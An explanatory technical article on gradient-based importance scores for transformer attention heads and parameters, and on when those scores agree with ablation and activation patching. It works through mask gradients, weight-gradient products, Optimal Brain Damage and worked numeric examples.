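# Gradient-based importance scores for attention heads and parameters in transformers, and when they agree with interventions

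## What attention heads are and what it means for one to matter

A gradient-based importance score rates one part of a neural network by how strongly the network's error responds to a small change in that part. In a transformer, the type of network behind almost all current language models, the part is often an attention head, a small unit that carries information from one word of a text to another. Engineers use the scores to choose heads they can delete to make a model smaller and faster. Interpretability researchers, who try to work out how a model arrives at its answers, use them to choose heads to study. One forward and one backward pass through the model are enough to score every head. Disabling or altering a head and observing the effect on the output is more direct, but it takes a separate run for every head. Anyone using the scores therefore needs to know when they rank the heads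 in the same order as the separate runs would.

### The residual stream and the heads that write to it

A language model splits a text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Inside the model, each token of the text starts out as a vector, a list of numbers. The list has 768 entries in GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model that researchers in this area often study because it is small enough to analyze in detail. Each layer then adds its output to the vector. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the running total the residual stream. Because layers can only add to the stream, a layer can erase something from it only by adding the negative.

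Each layer adds to the stream twice, first from its attention heads and then from an MLP (multilayer perceptron), a block that processes each token's vector separately. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, a survey of interpretability methods, write the two steps roughly as follows, ignoring some normalization:

$$x^{l,\text{mid}} = x^{l} + \sum_{h=1}^{H} \text{head}_{l,h}(x^{l}), \qquad x^{l+1} = x^{l,\text{mid}} + \text{MLP}_l(x^{l,\text{mid}})$$

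Here $x^l$ is the stream at layer $l$ and $H$ is the number of heads in the layer. Programmers usually stack the heads' results and multiply the stack by one large matrix, which Elhage and colleagues show is equivalent to this sum. Each head therefore contributes one term, and an experimenter can remove that term without changing the layer's other terms, although every later layer will then read a changed stream.

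A head works with four weight matrices. The query matrix $W_Q$ and the key matrix $W_K$ each turn a token's vector into a shorter one, of 64 numbers in GPT-2 small. The dot product of one token's query with another token's key gives a score, and a function, the softmax, turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one. The value matrix $W_V$ produces a third short vector for each token. The head averages these value vectors using the weights, and the output matrix $W_O$ converts the average back to 768 numbers:

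$$A = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{(xW_Q)(xW_K)^\top}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}} + M\right), \qquad \text{head}(x) = A\,(xW_V)\,W_O$$

The term $M$ blocks attention to later tokens. A head "attends to" a token when it gives that token a large weight. Queries and keys determine where a head reads from, while values and outputs determine what it writes. Kim (2026) points out in *Same Function, Different Gradients* that queries and keys affect the result only through their product, so one could double $W_Q$ and halve $W_K$ without changing what the model does. This is a problem for some gradient scores. Many recent models also use grouped-query attention, where several heads share one key matrix and one value matrix, so their heads are less separate than the formula suggests.

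### The loss and its gradient

The loss is a single number that measures how wrong the model is. For a language model, it is normally the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the correct next token. The loss is 0.71 if that probability is 0.49, and 3.0 if it is 0.05.

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) built a widely used test from sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...", where the right continuation is "Mary". Across 100,000 such sentences, GPT-2 small preferred the right name to the wrong one 99.3% of the time and gave it an average probability of 49%. Researchers often replace the loss on this task with the logit difference, the gap between the two names' scores before the model converts them to probabilities. For GPT-2 small, the average gap was 3.56.

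A gradient is a list of slopes, one for each quantity in the model. Each slope is the rate at which the loss would change if that quantity moved slightly and the rest of the computation responded. A forward pass runs the model on a text and computes the loss. A backward pass then applies the chain rule of calculus from the loss back through every layer, which gives the slope for every weight and every intermediate value. Training uses this procedure to adjust the weights, while scoring keeps the weights fixed and uses only the slopes. Slopes can be taken with respect to a head's weights, its output, or a multiplier on its output. Kim notes that these measure sensitivity to different variables, even though the chain rule links them.

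### Three ways to intervene on a head

An intervention overwrites a head's output during a run and measures the change:

$$\Delta = \mathcal{L}(\text{head output} \leftarrow r) - \mathcal{L}(\text{intact model})$$

The common methods differ in the replacement $r$, which can be illustrated with head 9 in layer 9 of GPT-2 small (counting both from zero). It belongs to a group that Wang and colleagues named Name Mover Heads. At the end of the Mary-and-John sentence, these heads attend mostly to "Mary" and write a vector that raises the score of "Mary" as the next token.

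Zero ablation sets $r$ to zero. *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?* (Michel, Levy and Neubig, 2019) implements it with a multiplier on each head's output, which is 1 in the normal model and 0 when the head is off. On the example sentence, this removes head 9's push towards "Mary" and everything else the head contributes, including whatever it adds to the stream regardless of the sentence. Later layers may depend on that constant part, which is one reason zero can be a bad replacement.

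Mean ablation sets $r$ to the head's average output over a reference set of texts. Wang and colleagues averaged over sentences with the same grammar but three unrelated names. Head 9 then still contributes the information common to all such sentences, for instance that the next token is a name, but not that the name is Mary.

Activation patching takes $r$ from one other run. Suppose we change one word of the example to get "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave a drink to", which calls for "John". We run the model on this second sentence and save the output of head 9, then run the original sentence again with the saved output in place of the head's own. If the head carries the name, the model's answer should shift from "Mary" towards "John". The procedure takes three forward passes, as *PatchLens* (2026), a guide to these methods for non-experts, explains. The two sentences share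 the same language, grammar and pair of names, so the patch tests only the difference in who gave the drink.

We can also patch in the other direction, inserting the head's output from the original sentence into the run on the altered one to see whether "Mary" comes back. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, warn that the two directions test different things. Inserting the altered output into the original run tests whether the head is necessary for the answer, while the reverse tests whether the head is sufficient to restore it.

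### Comparing two rankings

A gradient score and an intervention come in different units, so researchers usually compare the orders they put the heads in. Rank correlation measures the agreement between two orders on a scale from −1 (exactly reversed) through 0 (no relation) to 1 (identical). Spearman's rho, the more common version, works from the difference $d_i$ between the two ranks of each item. With $n$ items and no ties,

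$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

Suppose we remove five heads one at a time and rank them by how much harm this causes, from most to least, as A, B, C, D, E. A gradient score ranks them B, A, C, E, D. Four heads are one place off, so the squared differences sum to 4 and rho is 1 − 24/120 = 0.8. Kendall's tau compares the order of each pair of heads. The two rankings agree on eight of the ten pairs and disagree on two, so tau is (8 − 2)/10 = 0.6. A rho from one paper and a tau from another are therefore not directly comparable. Both measures also treat a swap at the top of the list the same as a swap at the bottom, although the order of A and B doesn't matter to someone who plans to delete the two weakest heads.

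Interventions also disagree with each other. In *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, Li and Janson (2024) used several methods to rank the 156 attention heads and MLP blocks of GPT-2 small on the Mary-and-John task. The ranking from activation patching, which they call counterfactual ablation, had a rank correlation of 0.825 with the ranking from mean ablation but only 0.590 with the ranking from zero ablation. A gradient score that reproduced the patching ranking perfectly would therefore have a correlation of only 0.590 with zero ablation, so saying that gradients "agree with interventions" means little without specifying which intervention.

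### What each method costs

GPT-2 small has 12 layers of 12 heads, or 144 heads in total. Zero-ablating each head on one prompt takes 144 forward passes, plus one for the intact model. Computing gradient-based scores for all the heads takes one forward pass and one backward pass. Nanda estimates in *Attribution Patching* that a backward pass takes about as much compute as two forward passes, so the gradient method takes the equivalent of 3 forward passes, compared with 145 for ablation. An efficient program can roughly halve the compute for ablation by not rerunning the layers below each ablated head, but a large gap remains.

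With 144 heads the slow method is still practical, so anyone who doubts a gradient score on a model this small can check it. The gap in compute between the two methods grows with the number of components. Nanda gives the example of GPT-2 XL, which has 1,200 heads. Patching each head separately at each position of a 100-token prompt takes 120,000 forward passes. A gradient approximation to the same patches needs a forward pass on each of the two prompts and one backward pass. That takes about as much compute as 4 forward passes, or roughly 30,000 times less. Nanda calls this comparison somewhat unfair, because a sensible experimenter would patch whole heads first and split only the interesting ones by position. For individual neurons, even patching in stages like this may not be enough. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, count 2.7 billion neuron-and-position combinations for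 Chinchilla 70B, a large Google DeepMind model, on a single prompt of 1,024 tokens.

### Three meanings of importance

Calling a head "important" can mean that the loss is sensitive to small changes in it, that removing it alone hurts performance, or that removing it hurts performance once other heads are also removed. A gradient measures only the sensitivity, so using it to decide what to delete assumes that sensitivity predicts the effect of removal. Li and Janson object that gradients are local, even when averaged over many inputs, and so can misjudge a component's overall importance in a highly nonlinear model.

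Small invented cases show how the meanings separate. Give heads A and B multipliers $a$ and $b$, both equal to 1 in the intact model and 0 after removal, and let the loss depend on them in one of three ways:

| Case | Loss | Size of slope in $a$, intact model | Loss after removing A | Loss after removing A and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The task needs both heads | $1 - ab$ | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Either head is enough | $(1-a)(1-b)$ | 0 | 0 | 1 |
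| Only A matters, and the loss is flat near $a = 1$ | $(1-a)^2$ | 0 | 1 | 1 |

When the task needs both heads, the gradient correctly predicts the effect of removing either one, but the two predictions add up to 2, while the true joint loss is 1. When either head is enough, the gradient and the single removal agree, but neither shows the effect of removing both. In the flat case, the gradient doesn't show even the effect of removing one head. Heimersheim and Nanda call the first two patterns AND and OR gates. They say that AND gates can occur in real transformers where a later head depends on an earlier one, and OR gates where heads back each other up.

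The Name Mover Heads in GPT-2 small have backups. They have among the largest direct effects on the answer of any heads in the model, so Wang and colleagues expected that ablating all of them at once would break the task. The logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads that do not normally copy the name took over. The researchers suspect the cause is dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network and so favors spare capacity. Because of these backups, testing one head at a time on the intact model would understate the Name Movers' importance and could miss the backups altogether. Michel and colleagues found that only 8 of 96 encoder heads in a translation model made a statistically significant difference when removed alone, and they call most heads redundant "given the rest of the model".

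Removing components together can do far more damage than removing each one alone would suggest. In *Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats*, Ye (2026) trained ten small transformers to sort lists of numbers and picked out components with large gradients but little effect when ablated alone. Ablating one of them lowered accuracy by 3.1 percentage points on average, and ablating each model's whole set lowered it by 43.8. Ye describes this as 14 times what the single results predict, but that figure compares the joint loss with the average single loss, and the sum of the single losses would be a fairer comparison. The joint loss still exceeds that sum. A set would need about 14 of a model's 20 components for the single losses to add up to 43.8 points, and Ye's cutoff selects only 35 attention heads across all ten models.

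No one can measure all the joint effects in a model like GPT-2 small, whose 144 heads form 10,296 pairs and about 2 × 10⁴³ possible sets. Shapley values, a method from game theory, define a component's importance as a weighted average of its effect over all such sets. In all but very small models, researchers can only estimate these values from a sample of sets.

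## How the gradient scores are computed

Computing a gradient score requires four choices: which number to differentiate (usually the loss), which quantity in the model to differentiate it with respect to, how to reduce an array of gradients to a single number, and how to combine results across examples. Zhang and colleagues describe two common options for the third choice. One uses the size of the gradient alone. The other multiplies the gradient by the quantity itself, so a head with an output of zero scores zero however large its gradient is. The two methods can rank the same heads differently.

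### The mask gradient

Michel and colleagues reuse the multiplier from their ablation experiments, written $\xi_h$ for head $h$, and score the head by the slope of the loss at $\xi_h = 1$:

$$I_h = \mathbb{E}_{x}\left|\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(x)}{\partial \xi_h}\right|$$

The symbol $\mathbb{E}_x$ stands for an average over examples $x$, and the absolute value stops examples with opposite signs from cancelling. Lu, Chu and colleagues (2025), in *Reallocating Attention Across Layers to Reduce Multimodal Hallucination*, turn the formula into a program, which runs roughly as follows:

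1. Freeze the weights and multiply every head's output by a gate, a number set to 1. The model's answers stay the same.
2. Run the model forward on one example and compute the loss.
3. Run backward and read off the slope at each gate.
4. Take absolute values, add them to a running total for each head, and divide by the number of examples at the end.

The program never updates the gates. Before step 4, a negative slope means that increasing a head's gate would lower the loss, so the head is helping on that example. Lu and colleagues keep the sign as an option for telling helpful heads from harmful ones.

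To score heads, the gates have to go before the output matrix. Lu and colleagues describe cutting the layer's output into one slice per head after the output matrix is applied. Each slice then contains something from every head, so gates at that point would score slices of the layer's output rather than heads. In the same paper, when they rescale heads to improve the model's answers, they do so before the output matrix.

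### Why the mask gradient equals a product

A program can get the same number without any gates. Let $H$ be the head's output, a table with one row per token and one column per dimension, and let $Y = \xi_h H$ be what reaches the rest of the model. The loss depends on $\xi_h$ only through $Y$, so the chain rule gives

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial \xi_h} = \sum_{t,i} \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial Y_{ti}}\,\frac{\partial Y_{ti}}{\partial \xi_h} = \sum_{t,i} \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial Y_{ti}}\,H_{ti}$$

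At $\xi_h = 1$, $Y$ and $H$ are the same table, and the right-hand side is the activation-gradient product, which multiplies each entry of the head's output by the slope at that entry and sums the results. The program saves the outputs on the forward pass and the slopes on the backward pass. This helps with batches because the program can compute one product per example and then take absolute values, as the formula requires. A gate shared by the whole batch would give only a single slope, in which the examples have already partly cancelled.

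*Entropy Meets Importance* (Choi, Son and colleagues, 2025) computes the product from the head's short output vectors, before multiplying them by the output matrix $W_O$. The result is the same as with the full-width output. If $Z$ is the short output and $G$ is the slope at the full-width output $ZW_O$, then the slope at $Z$ is $GW_O^\top$, and the product of $Z$ with $GW_O^\top$ equals the product of $ZW_O$ with $G$.

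Leaving out the multiplication by the head's output changes the score substantially. *Pruning for Performance* (2025), a study of idiom and metaphor classification in Konkani, cites Michel and colleagues for its score, but its formula only averages the absolute gradient at the head's output, without multiplying by that output. All the heads in a layer add their outputs to the same stream, so the same small change to any head's output has the same effect on the loss. The gradient at the full-width output is therefore the same for every head in the layer and can't rank them. Before the output matrix, the gradients differ, but only because the heads have different $W_O$. In both cases, the score doesn't account for the size of the head's output.

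### Scores from the weights

The weight-gradient product applies the same multiplication to weights:

$$T_h = \left|\sum_{w \in h} w\,\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial w}\right|$$

To score a head after a backward pass, the program multiplies each weight by its gradient and sums the products over the part of each matrix that belongs to the head. Some programs take the absolute value or the square of each product before summing, so that positive and negative products don't cancel. *Ensembling Pruned Attention Heads For Uncertainty-Aware Efficient Transformers* (2025) scores heads from their query, key and value weights and the gradients of those weights on a small calibration set. It prunes one layer at a time, recomputing the gradients on the smaller model before pruning the next. Kim notes that LLM-Pruner, a tool for compressing language models, also uses weight derivatives to rank groups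 of parameters.

The signed sum over $W_V$ alone, or over $W_O$ alone, equals the mask gradient if the head has no bias terms (constants added to the values), because doubling either matrix doubles the head's output. Scaling up the query and key matrices instead makes the head's attention more concentrated, and scaling them down to zero spreads its attention equally over the tokens available to it. A sum over $W_Q$, $W_K$ and $W_V$ therefore mixes the effect of shrinking the head's output with the effect of making its attention more even.

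The raw gradient norm drops the weights and keeps only the slopes. Ye computes

$$G_h = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B}\frac{1}{\sqrt{N_h}}\,\big\|\nabla_{W_h}\mathcal{L}_b\big\|_F$$

where $B = 50$ is the number of batches, $N_h$ is the number of weights in the component, and the norm is the square root of the sum of squared slopes. For each batch, the program runs one backward pass, squares the slopes, sums them, takes the root and divides. Ye uses only the value and output matrices, to keep the score to what the head writes and leave out where it looks. He cites Michel and colleagues as an example of gradient magnitude in use, although their score is the mask gradient. Evidence about one of these scores doesn't automatically carry over to the other.

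Other papers average the gradient norm differently, mostly to score whole layers. *What Does Layer-Importance Reveal About Transformers and State-Space Models?* (2026) computes the norm for each example and then averages the norms, so gradients from different examples can't cancel out as they can within Ye's batches of 64. *CascadeFormer* (2026) sums each layer's norm over training steps and divides by the total for all layers. This gives the layer's share of the gradient during training, which may not match its sensitivity in the finished model.

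The squared gradient skips the root. Legate, Aljundi and Belilovsky (2026), in *Optimal Hydra*, use it for federated learning, where many devices train one model together without sharing their data. Devices with little memory keep only some of the heads, and each one chooses them by a score on its own data:

$$s_h = \sum_{i,j} (G_Q)_{ij}^2 + (G_K)_{ij}^2 + (G_V)_{ij}^2$$

where $G_Q$, $G_K$ and $G_V$ are the gradients of the head's query, key and value matrices. The value term turned out to dominate in their experiments, so they dropped the other two. On a single batch, squaring a norm can't change the order of the heads. Over several batches it can, because large values count for more. A head with norms of 1 and 5 on two batches has a lower mean norm than a head with 3.5 on both (3 against 3.5) but a higher mean square (13 against 12.25).

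Squaring each example's gradient and then averaging the squares gives the diagonal of the empirical Fisher information, and papers often call such scores "Fisher" scores. Not all of them measure importance. *BOSCH* (2026) adapts a pruning score of this type by multiplying each attention weight by its gradient and squaring the result. It then groups the squares by the distance between the two tokens and computes the share that falls within a short window. A high score means that a head works mostly on nearby text, whether or not the model needs that head.

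### The Greedy-Gnorm rule

Guo and Sheridan (2026), in *Greedy-Gnorm*, multiply three gradient norms together:

$$S_h = \mathbb{E}_x\|\nabla_{W_Q}F\| \cdot \mathbb{E}_x\|\nabla_{W_K}F\| \cdot \mathbb{E}_x\|\nabla_{W_V}F\|$$

The program averages each norm over the sentences, then multiplies the three averages. The calculation doesn't use the output matrix. $F$ is the length of the model's output vector, for instance the vector of scores for the possible answers, rather than the loss, so the ranking doesn't depend on which answers are correct. Guo and Sheridan say that any differentiable number could be used, including the loss, and they leave the comparison to future work.

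The method is "greedy" in that it repeatedly removes the head with the lowest $S_h$ and recomputes all the gradients on the smaller model. A model with 144 heads needs up to 144 rounds of backward passes over the data, compared with one round if the scores are computed only once. Guo and Sheridan argue that the extra work is necessary because removing one head changes the gradients of the others, including those in other layers.

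The paper is less clear about the data. According to the abstract, the gradients come from a hold-out validation set. In the printed algorithm, the gradients and the accuracy of each pruned model are computed on the same sentences. According to the experiments section, however, accuracy is measured on held-out test sets. If the experiments followed the printed algorithm, the reported accuracy would probably be somewhat too high, since the sentences used to measure it would also have determined which heads to remove.

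### Two tiny heads

We can compare the scores on a layer so small that each weight matrix is a single number. The text has two tokens, with stream values 2 and 1, and we look at what two heads write at the second token. Both heads have $W_Q = 1.1$ and $W_K = 1$. Head A has $W_V = 1$ and $W_O = 1$, while head B has $W_V = 0.25$ and $W_O = 2$.

The second token's query is 1.1 and the two keys are 2 and 1, so the attention scores are 2.2 and 1.1, which the softmax turns into weights of 0.75 and 0.25. The weighted average of the stream values is 1.75. Head A writes 1.75 × 1 × 1 = 1.75 and head B writes 1.75 × 0.25 × 2 = 0.875. Both add to the same stream, so the loss has the same slope at both outputs. If that slope is −1, both heads are helping to lower the loss.

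The chain rule then gives the slope at each weight. For $W_V$ it is −1 × 1.75 × $W_O$, or −1.75 for A and −3.5 for B. For $W_O$ it is −1.75 for A and −0.44 for B. The slopes at $W_Q$ and $W_K$ are small (−0.187 and −0.206 respectively for A, and half those values for B) because these weights act only by shifting attention between the two tokens. For Greedy-Gnorm we take the loss as $F$.

| Score (absolute value) | Head A | Head B | Ranked higher |
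|---|---|---|---|
| Mask gradient, or activation-gradient product | 1.75 | 0.88 | A |
| Gradient at the output, not multiplied | 1 | 1 | tie |
| Weight-gradient product over $W_Q$, $W_K$, $W_V$ | 2.16 | 1.08 | A |
| Raw gradient norm of $W_V$ and $W_O$, divided by $\sqrt{2}$ | 1.75 | 2.49 | B |
| Squared gradient of $W_Q$, $W_K$, $W_V$ | 3.14 | 12.27 | B |
| Squared gradient of $W_V$ only | 3.06 | 12.25 | B |
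| Greedy-Gnorm | 0.07 | 0.03 | A |

Head B scores higher on the raw and squared gradients because its large output weight amplifies any change to its value weight. Its value weight is small, however, and the scores that multiply the gradient by the weight or the output reflect this. The value term also makes up nearly all of the squared gradient, as Legate and colleagues found in real models.

Greedy-Gnorm agrees with the mask gradient here, but multiplying head A's query weight by five breaks the agreement. The head then puts 99.6% of its attention on the first token and outputs 2.00, so its mask gradient rises from 1.75 to 2.00. But the softmax is now saturated and barely responds to changes in its inputs, so the gradients at the query and key weights fall to 0.004 and 0.022, and the product of the three norms drops to 0.0002. Greedy-Gnorm would therefore remove head A first. Any rule that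 multiplies these norms gives low scores to heads that attend almost entirely to one token, however much the model relies on what they copy.

### Normalizing by size and by layer

Dividing by $\sqrt{N_h}$, as Ye does, turns the norm into the typical slope of a single weight. This doesn't change the ranking of heads within a model whose heads are all the same size, but it does affect comparisons between heads and MLP blocks. In Ye's models, an attention matrix of 128 × 32 has 4,096 weights and an MLP matrix of 128 × 512 has 65,536. If every weight had a slope of 0.01, the two norms would be 0.64 and 2.56, and dividing by 64 and 256 would bring both back to 0.01. Someone who wants to delete whole components may not want this correction, since deleting the MLP removes all 65,536 weights. The mask gradient avoids the issue because each component has one multiplier, whatever its size.

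Layer normalization of the scores (unrelated to the operation of that name inside the model) changes more. Michel and colleagues divide each head's score by the combined size of the scores in its layer $l$:

$$\tilde{I}_{l,h} = \frac{I_{l,h}}{\sqrt{\sum_{h'} I_{l,h'}^2}}$$

Suppose one layer has two heads with scores of 0.03 and 0.04, and another has two with 0.3 and 0.4. Dividing each score by its layer's $\ell_2$ norm gives 0.6 and 0.8 in both layers, so the head that had 0.04 ranks above the head that had 0.3. The order within each layer stays the same, but the scores no longer show which layer matters more. The highest-scoring head in a layer of 12 always gets at least $1/\sqrt{12}$, or about 0.29, even if the model could do without the whole layer.

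There can be good reasons to discard differences between layers. In Ye's sorting models, the average norm of a head's gradient was 0.139, 0.172, 0.093 and 0.052 in layers one to four, so a ranking across the whole model favors early heads almost regardless of what they do. Ye's division by parameter count preserves these differences, whereas normalizing within each layer would remove them. Choosing between the two means guessing whether the differences reflect importance or just position.

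Lu and colleagues normalize the scores by dividing them either by their sum within the layer or by their sum over the whole model. The second option only changes the units. Choi and colleagues rescale the scores so that the lowest head in the model gets 0 and the highest gets 1, which also only changes the units if the score is used alone. But they then add a second score, based on how widely each head spreads its attention, with a weight tuned for each task. The rescaling then affects the result, because one head with an extreme gradient score pushes all the others close to 0, so their ranking depends mainly on the second score.

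### Choosing the loss and the data

Two programs that use the same formula can produce different rankings if they use different data or take the loss on different tokens. Michel and colleagues average over all or part of the training data, and for their translation model they use public test sets from 2009 to 2012. Bansal, Gopalakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Scale for In-Context Learning*, score the heads of the language model OPT-66B on 14 question-answering and reasoning datasets, then average each head's scores over the datasets. They take the loss only on the answer tokens, so a head's output on the question tokens counts only as far as it affects the answer. The model has 4,608 heads, too many for them to remove one at a time, so they use gradients for the heads and real removals for the 64 MLP blocks. Lu and colleagues take the loss on a single token, which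 ranks the heads for one step of one answer.

JadAllah, Akhter and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Scoring of Transformer Attention Heads in Learning Tabular Data*, compute the activation-gradient product during training. Their model has 48 heads and reads rows of tables, and they train it on 40 datasets. At each epoch, or pass through the data, they score every head over the full training set. They appear to sum over the rows of each mini-batch before taking the absolute value, whereas Michel and colleagues take one absolute value per example.

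In some runs, JadAllah and colleagues also feed the scores back into the model. After a warm-up period, they divide each head's score by the L2 norm of its layer's scores and multiply the head's output by the result, $\xi_h$, during the next epoch. The squares of a layer's eight multipliers sum to 1, so eight equally important heads would each run at 0.35 of their normal strength. The scores are still computed from the product of the head's output and its gradient before the multiplier is applied. Once $\xi_h$ is no longer 1, the chain rule makes that product equal to $\xi_h\,\partial\mathcal{L}/\partial\xi_h$ instead of the mask gradient $\partial\mathcal{L}/\partial\xi_h$. A head running at a tenth of its strength therefore gets a tenth of the score that the mask gradient would give it, so a head that scores low in one epoch will tend to score low in the next.

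## Why a gradient should predict the effect of removing a component

Removing a head changes its multiplier $\xi$ from 1 to 0, but the mask gradient is the slope of the loss only at $\xi = 1$. *Skeletonization* (Mozer and Smolensky, 1988), a paper on trimming small networks, proposed using this slope to predict the effect of the removal. The prediction assumes that the slope stays roughly the same between 1 and 0.

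On their simplest task, the slope identified the input that mattered but greatly underestimated the effect of removing it. The network had four inputs and needed only one. Removing that input raised the error by 5.36, averaged over 100 trained networks, while the slope predicted an increase of 0.46. For the other three inputs, both numbers were close to zero.

### From a slope to a removal

Let $\mathcal{L}(\xi)$ be the loss as a function of one head's multiplier, with everything else in the model free to respond. If the loss is smooth, the exact effect of removal is

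$$\mathcal{L}(0) - \mathcal{L}(1) = -\int_0^1 \mathcal{L}'(\xi)\,d\xi$$

The true effect is therefore the average slope between 0 and 1, with the sign reversed. The mask gradient replaces that average with the slope at one end. A Taylor expansion around $\xi = 1$ shows what this leaves out:

$$\mathcal{L}(0) - \mathcal{L}(1) = -\mathcal{L}'(1) + \tfrac{1}{2}\mathcal{L}''(1) - \tfrac{1}{6}\mathcal{L}'''(1) + \dots$$

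The first term on the right is the first-order estimate, and the second corrects for curvature. Suppose the slope at 1 is −0.3 and the second derivative is a constant 0.4. The gradient predicts that removal will raise the loss by 0.3. But the slope steepens to −0.7 as the multiplier falls to 0, so the average slope is −0.5 and the loss actually rises by 0.5.

Taylor estimates usually work because the step is small, which makes its square and cube smaller still. Here the step has length 1, so its higher powers don't shrink, and the estimate is good only if the higher derivatives are small. One reason to expect this is that a head adds only one of many terms to the residual stream, so removing it changes little of the input to later layers. Kramár and colleagues therefore expect gradient estimates to work better for heads and neurons than for whole layers. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution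 Patching Lies*, add that much of the route from a component to the output is linear or nearly so, including the additions to the stream and the final conversion to token scores.

The activation-gradient product equals the mask gradient, so it is a first-order estimate of the same removal. The weight-gradient product estimates the effect of setting weights to zero. Zeroing $W_V$ alone or $W_O$ alone also removes the head, but including $W_Q$ and $W_K$ makes the estimate worse. In the earlier example with one-number matrices, head A had a mask gradient of 1.75 and a weight-gradient product of 2.16 over its query, key and value weights. Zeroing the value weight already removes the head's output, so zeroing the other two has no further effect, but the linear estimate still adds 0.41 for them.

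The same reasoning applies when an experimenter replaces a head's output $a$ with some other value $r$. The first-order estimate of the change in loss is the slope at the output times the displacement, $(r - a)\cdot\nabla_a\mathcal{L}$. Zero ablation sets $r = 0$, while activation patching sets $r$ to the head's output on a contrasting sentence. Suppose the original output is 10 (a single number, for simplicity), the slope is −0.2, and the output on the contrasting sentence is 9. The estimated increase in loss is then 2 for zero ablation and 0.2 for activation patching. A mask gradient can therefore predict the effect of zero ablation very well and still rank heads wrongly for activation patching.

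### What the raw gradient norm leaves out

When a component's weights $w$ change by a small amount $\delta$, the loss changes by about $g\cdot\delta$, where $g$ is the gradient. Removing the component sets its weights to zero, so $\delta = -w$ and this estimate becomes $-g\cdot w$. *Calibration-Preserving Pruning* (2026), a method for deleting individual weights, multiplies each gradient by its weight for this reason. The raw gradient norm $\|g\|$ does not include this displacement and is, to first order, the largest change in loss that any step of length 1 could cause.

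A weight of 0.01 with a slope of 5 has a raw gradient ten times larger than a weight of 2 with a slope of 0.5, but deleting the first changes the loss by about 0.05, while deleting the second changes it by about 1. With several weights, the gradient norm also doesn't account for direction. If a component has weights (3, 4) and gradient (4, −3), the gradient norm is 5, but the dot product of the weights and gradient is 12 − 12 = 0, so shrinking the weights towards zero has no first-order effect on the loss.

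The first-order estimate and the gradient norm are related by $|w\cdot g| \le \|w\|\,\|g\|$. A component with small weights and a small gradient norm must therefore have a small estimate, but a large gradient norm does not guarantee a large one. The raw norm would rank components correctly if their weights were all about the same size and lay at about the same angle to their gradients. The Taylor expansion does not imply either condition. The squared gradient and the Greedy-Gnorm product also leave out the weights, so the same objection applies. All these scores may still correlate with the effect of removal in practice, but the first-order argument gives no reason to expect it. The raw norm suits other purposes, such as predicting how much random noise of a fixed size in the weights would change the loss.

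### Optimal Brain Damage

*Optimal Brain Damage* (Le Cun, Denker and Solla, 1990) argued that the first-order term is the wrong one to use. Training moves the weights towards a local minimum of the average training loss, where the average gradient for every weight is zero. The average mask gradient is then zero too, because scaling a head's output is the same as scaling its output matrix $W_O$. The first-order estimate of the change in average loss from removing any head would therefore be zero.

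What remains is curvature. For a set $S$ of heads removed together, with $g_i$ the slope at head $i$'s multiplier and $H$ the table of second derivatives (the Hessian), the second-order estimate is

$$\Delta\mathcal{L} \approx -\sum_{i\in S} g_i + \frac{1}{2}\sum_{i\in S} H_{ii} + \sum_{i<j;\; i,j\in S} H_{ij}$$

The last sum contains the interactions between pairs. Le Cun and colleagues worked with individual weights, and their network of about 2,600 parameters already had a Hessian of 6.5 million entries, too many for them to compute. They made three simplifications:

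- They dropped the first sum, on the grounds that training had converged.
- They dropped the interactions, so that the cost of deleting several weights is the sum of the separate costs.
- They dropped all terms beyond the second order.

Each weight $u_k$ has a saliency score of $\tfrac{1}{2}h_{kk}u_k^2$, where $h_{kk}$ is the curvature of the loss in that weight. A weight of 0.1 with a curvature of 100 has a saliency of 0.5, while a weight of 1 with a curvature of 0.2 has a saliency of 0.1, so deleting the larger weight should increase the loss less. All the scores come from one extra backward calculation, which takes about as much computation as the gradient.

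Le Cun and colleagues tested the prediction on a network that read handwritten digits from postal codes. Deleting weights in order of saliency raised the error much less than deleting the smallest weights first. The sum of the saliencies matched the actual rise in error until they had deleted about 800 weights, or 30% of the total. After that, the error rose more than predicted. They attributed this to the two other simplifications, since interactions matter more as more weights are deleted, and higher-order terms matter more once the deletions reach the larger weights. *Sparsity in Deep Learning* (2021), a survey of pruning, states the underlying condition that the curvature must stay constant along the whole path from the intact network to the pruned one.

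Computing the interactions becomes practical with head multipliers in place of weights. For the 144 heads of GPT-2 small, the Hessian has 20,736 entries. Each extra backward pass through the gradient gives one row, so 144 passes give the full Hessian and, with it, a second-order estimate for every pair of heads. Removing the pairs one by one would take 10,296 runs. For single heads, this method saves nothing, because 144 extra backward passes take more compute than removing each head and measuring the effect.

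### Whether the first-order term really vanishes

Kwon, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *A Fast Post-Training Pruning Framework for Transformers*, applied the 1990 argument to attention heads. They expanded the loss in the head multipliers around 1, dropped the gradient term by assuming the model had converged, and approximated the curvature with squared gradients. Their models had been fine-tuned on the task, and they scored heads on one or two thousand examples from the same training set, so their setup met the argument's conditions about as closely as pruning ever does.

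Large language models are usually further from those conditions. *MoreauPruner* (2024), a pruning method for these models, points out that the texts used for scoring normally lie outside the training data, so the gradient on them may not be zero. The task also matters, because a model trained on general text may be near a minimum for text as a whole but not for sentences about Mary and John. *Taxonomy of Saliency Metrics for Channel Pruning* (2019) reports that zero gradients were rare in ordinary trained image networks, and that putting the first-order term back into the second-order score improved pruning significantly.

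Many training runs minimize the loss plus a penalty of $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\|w\|^2$ on the weights. At a minimum of that sum, the gradient of the loss alone is $-\lambda w$ rather than zero, so the first-order estimate of the effect of removing the weights is $\lambda\|w\|^2$. This estimate measures only how large the weights are, which can be computed without a backward pass.

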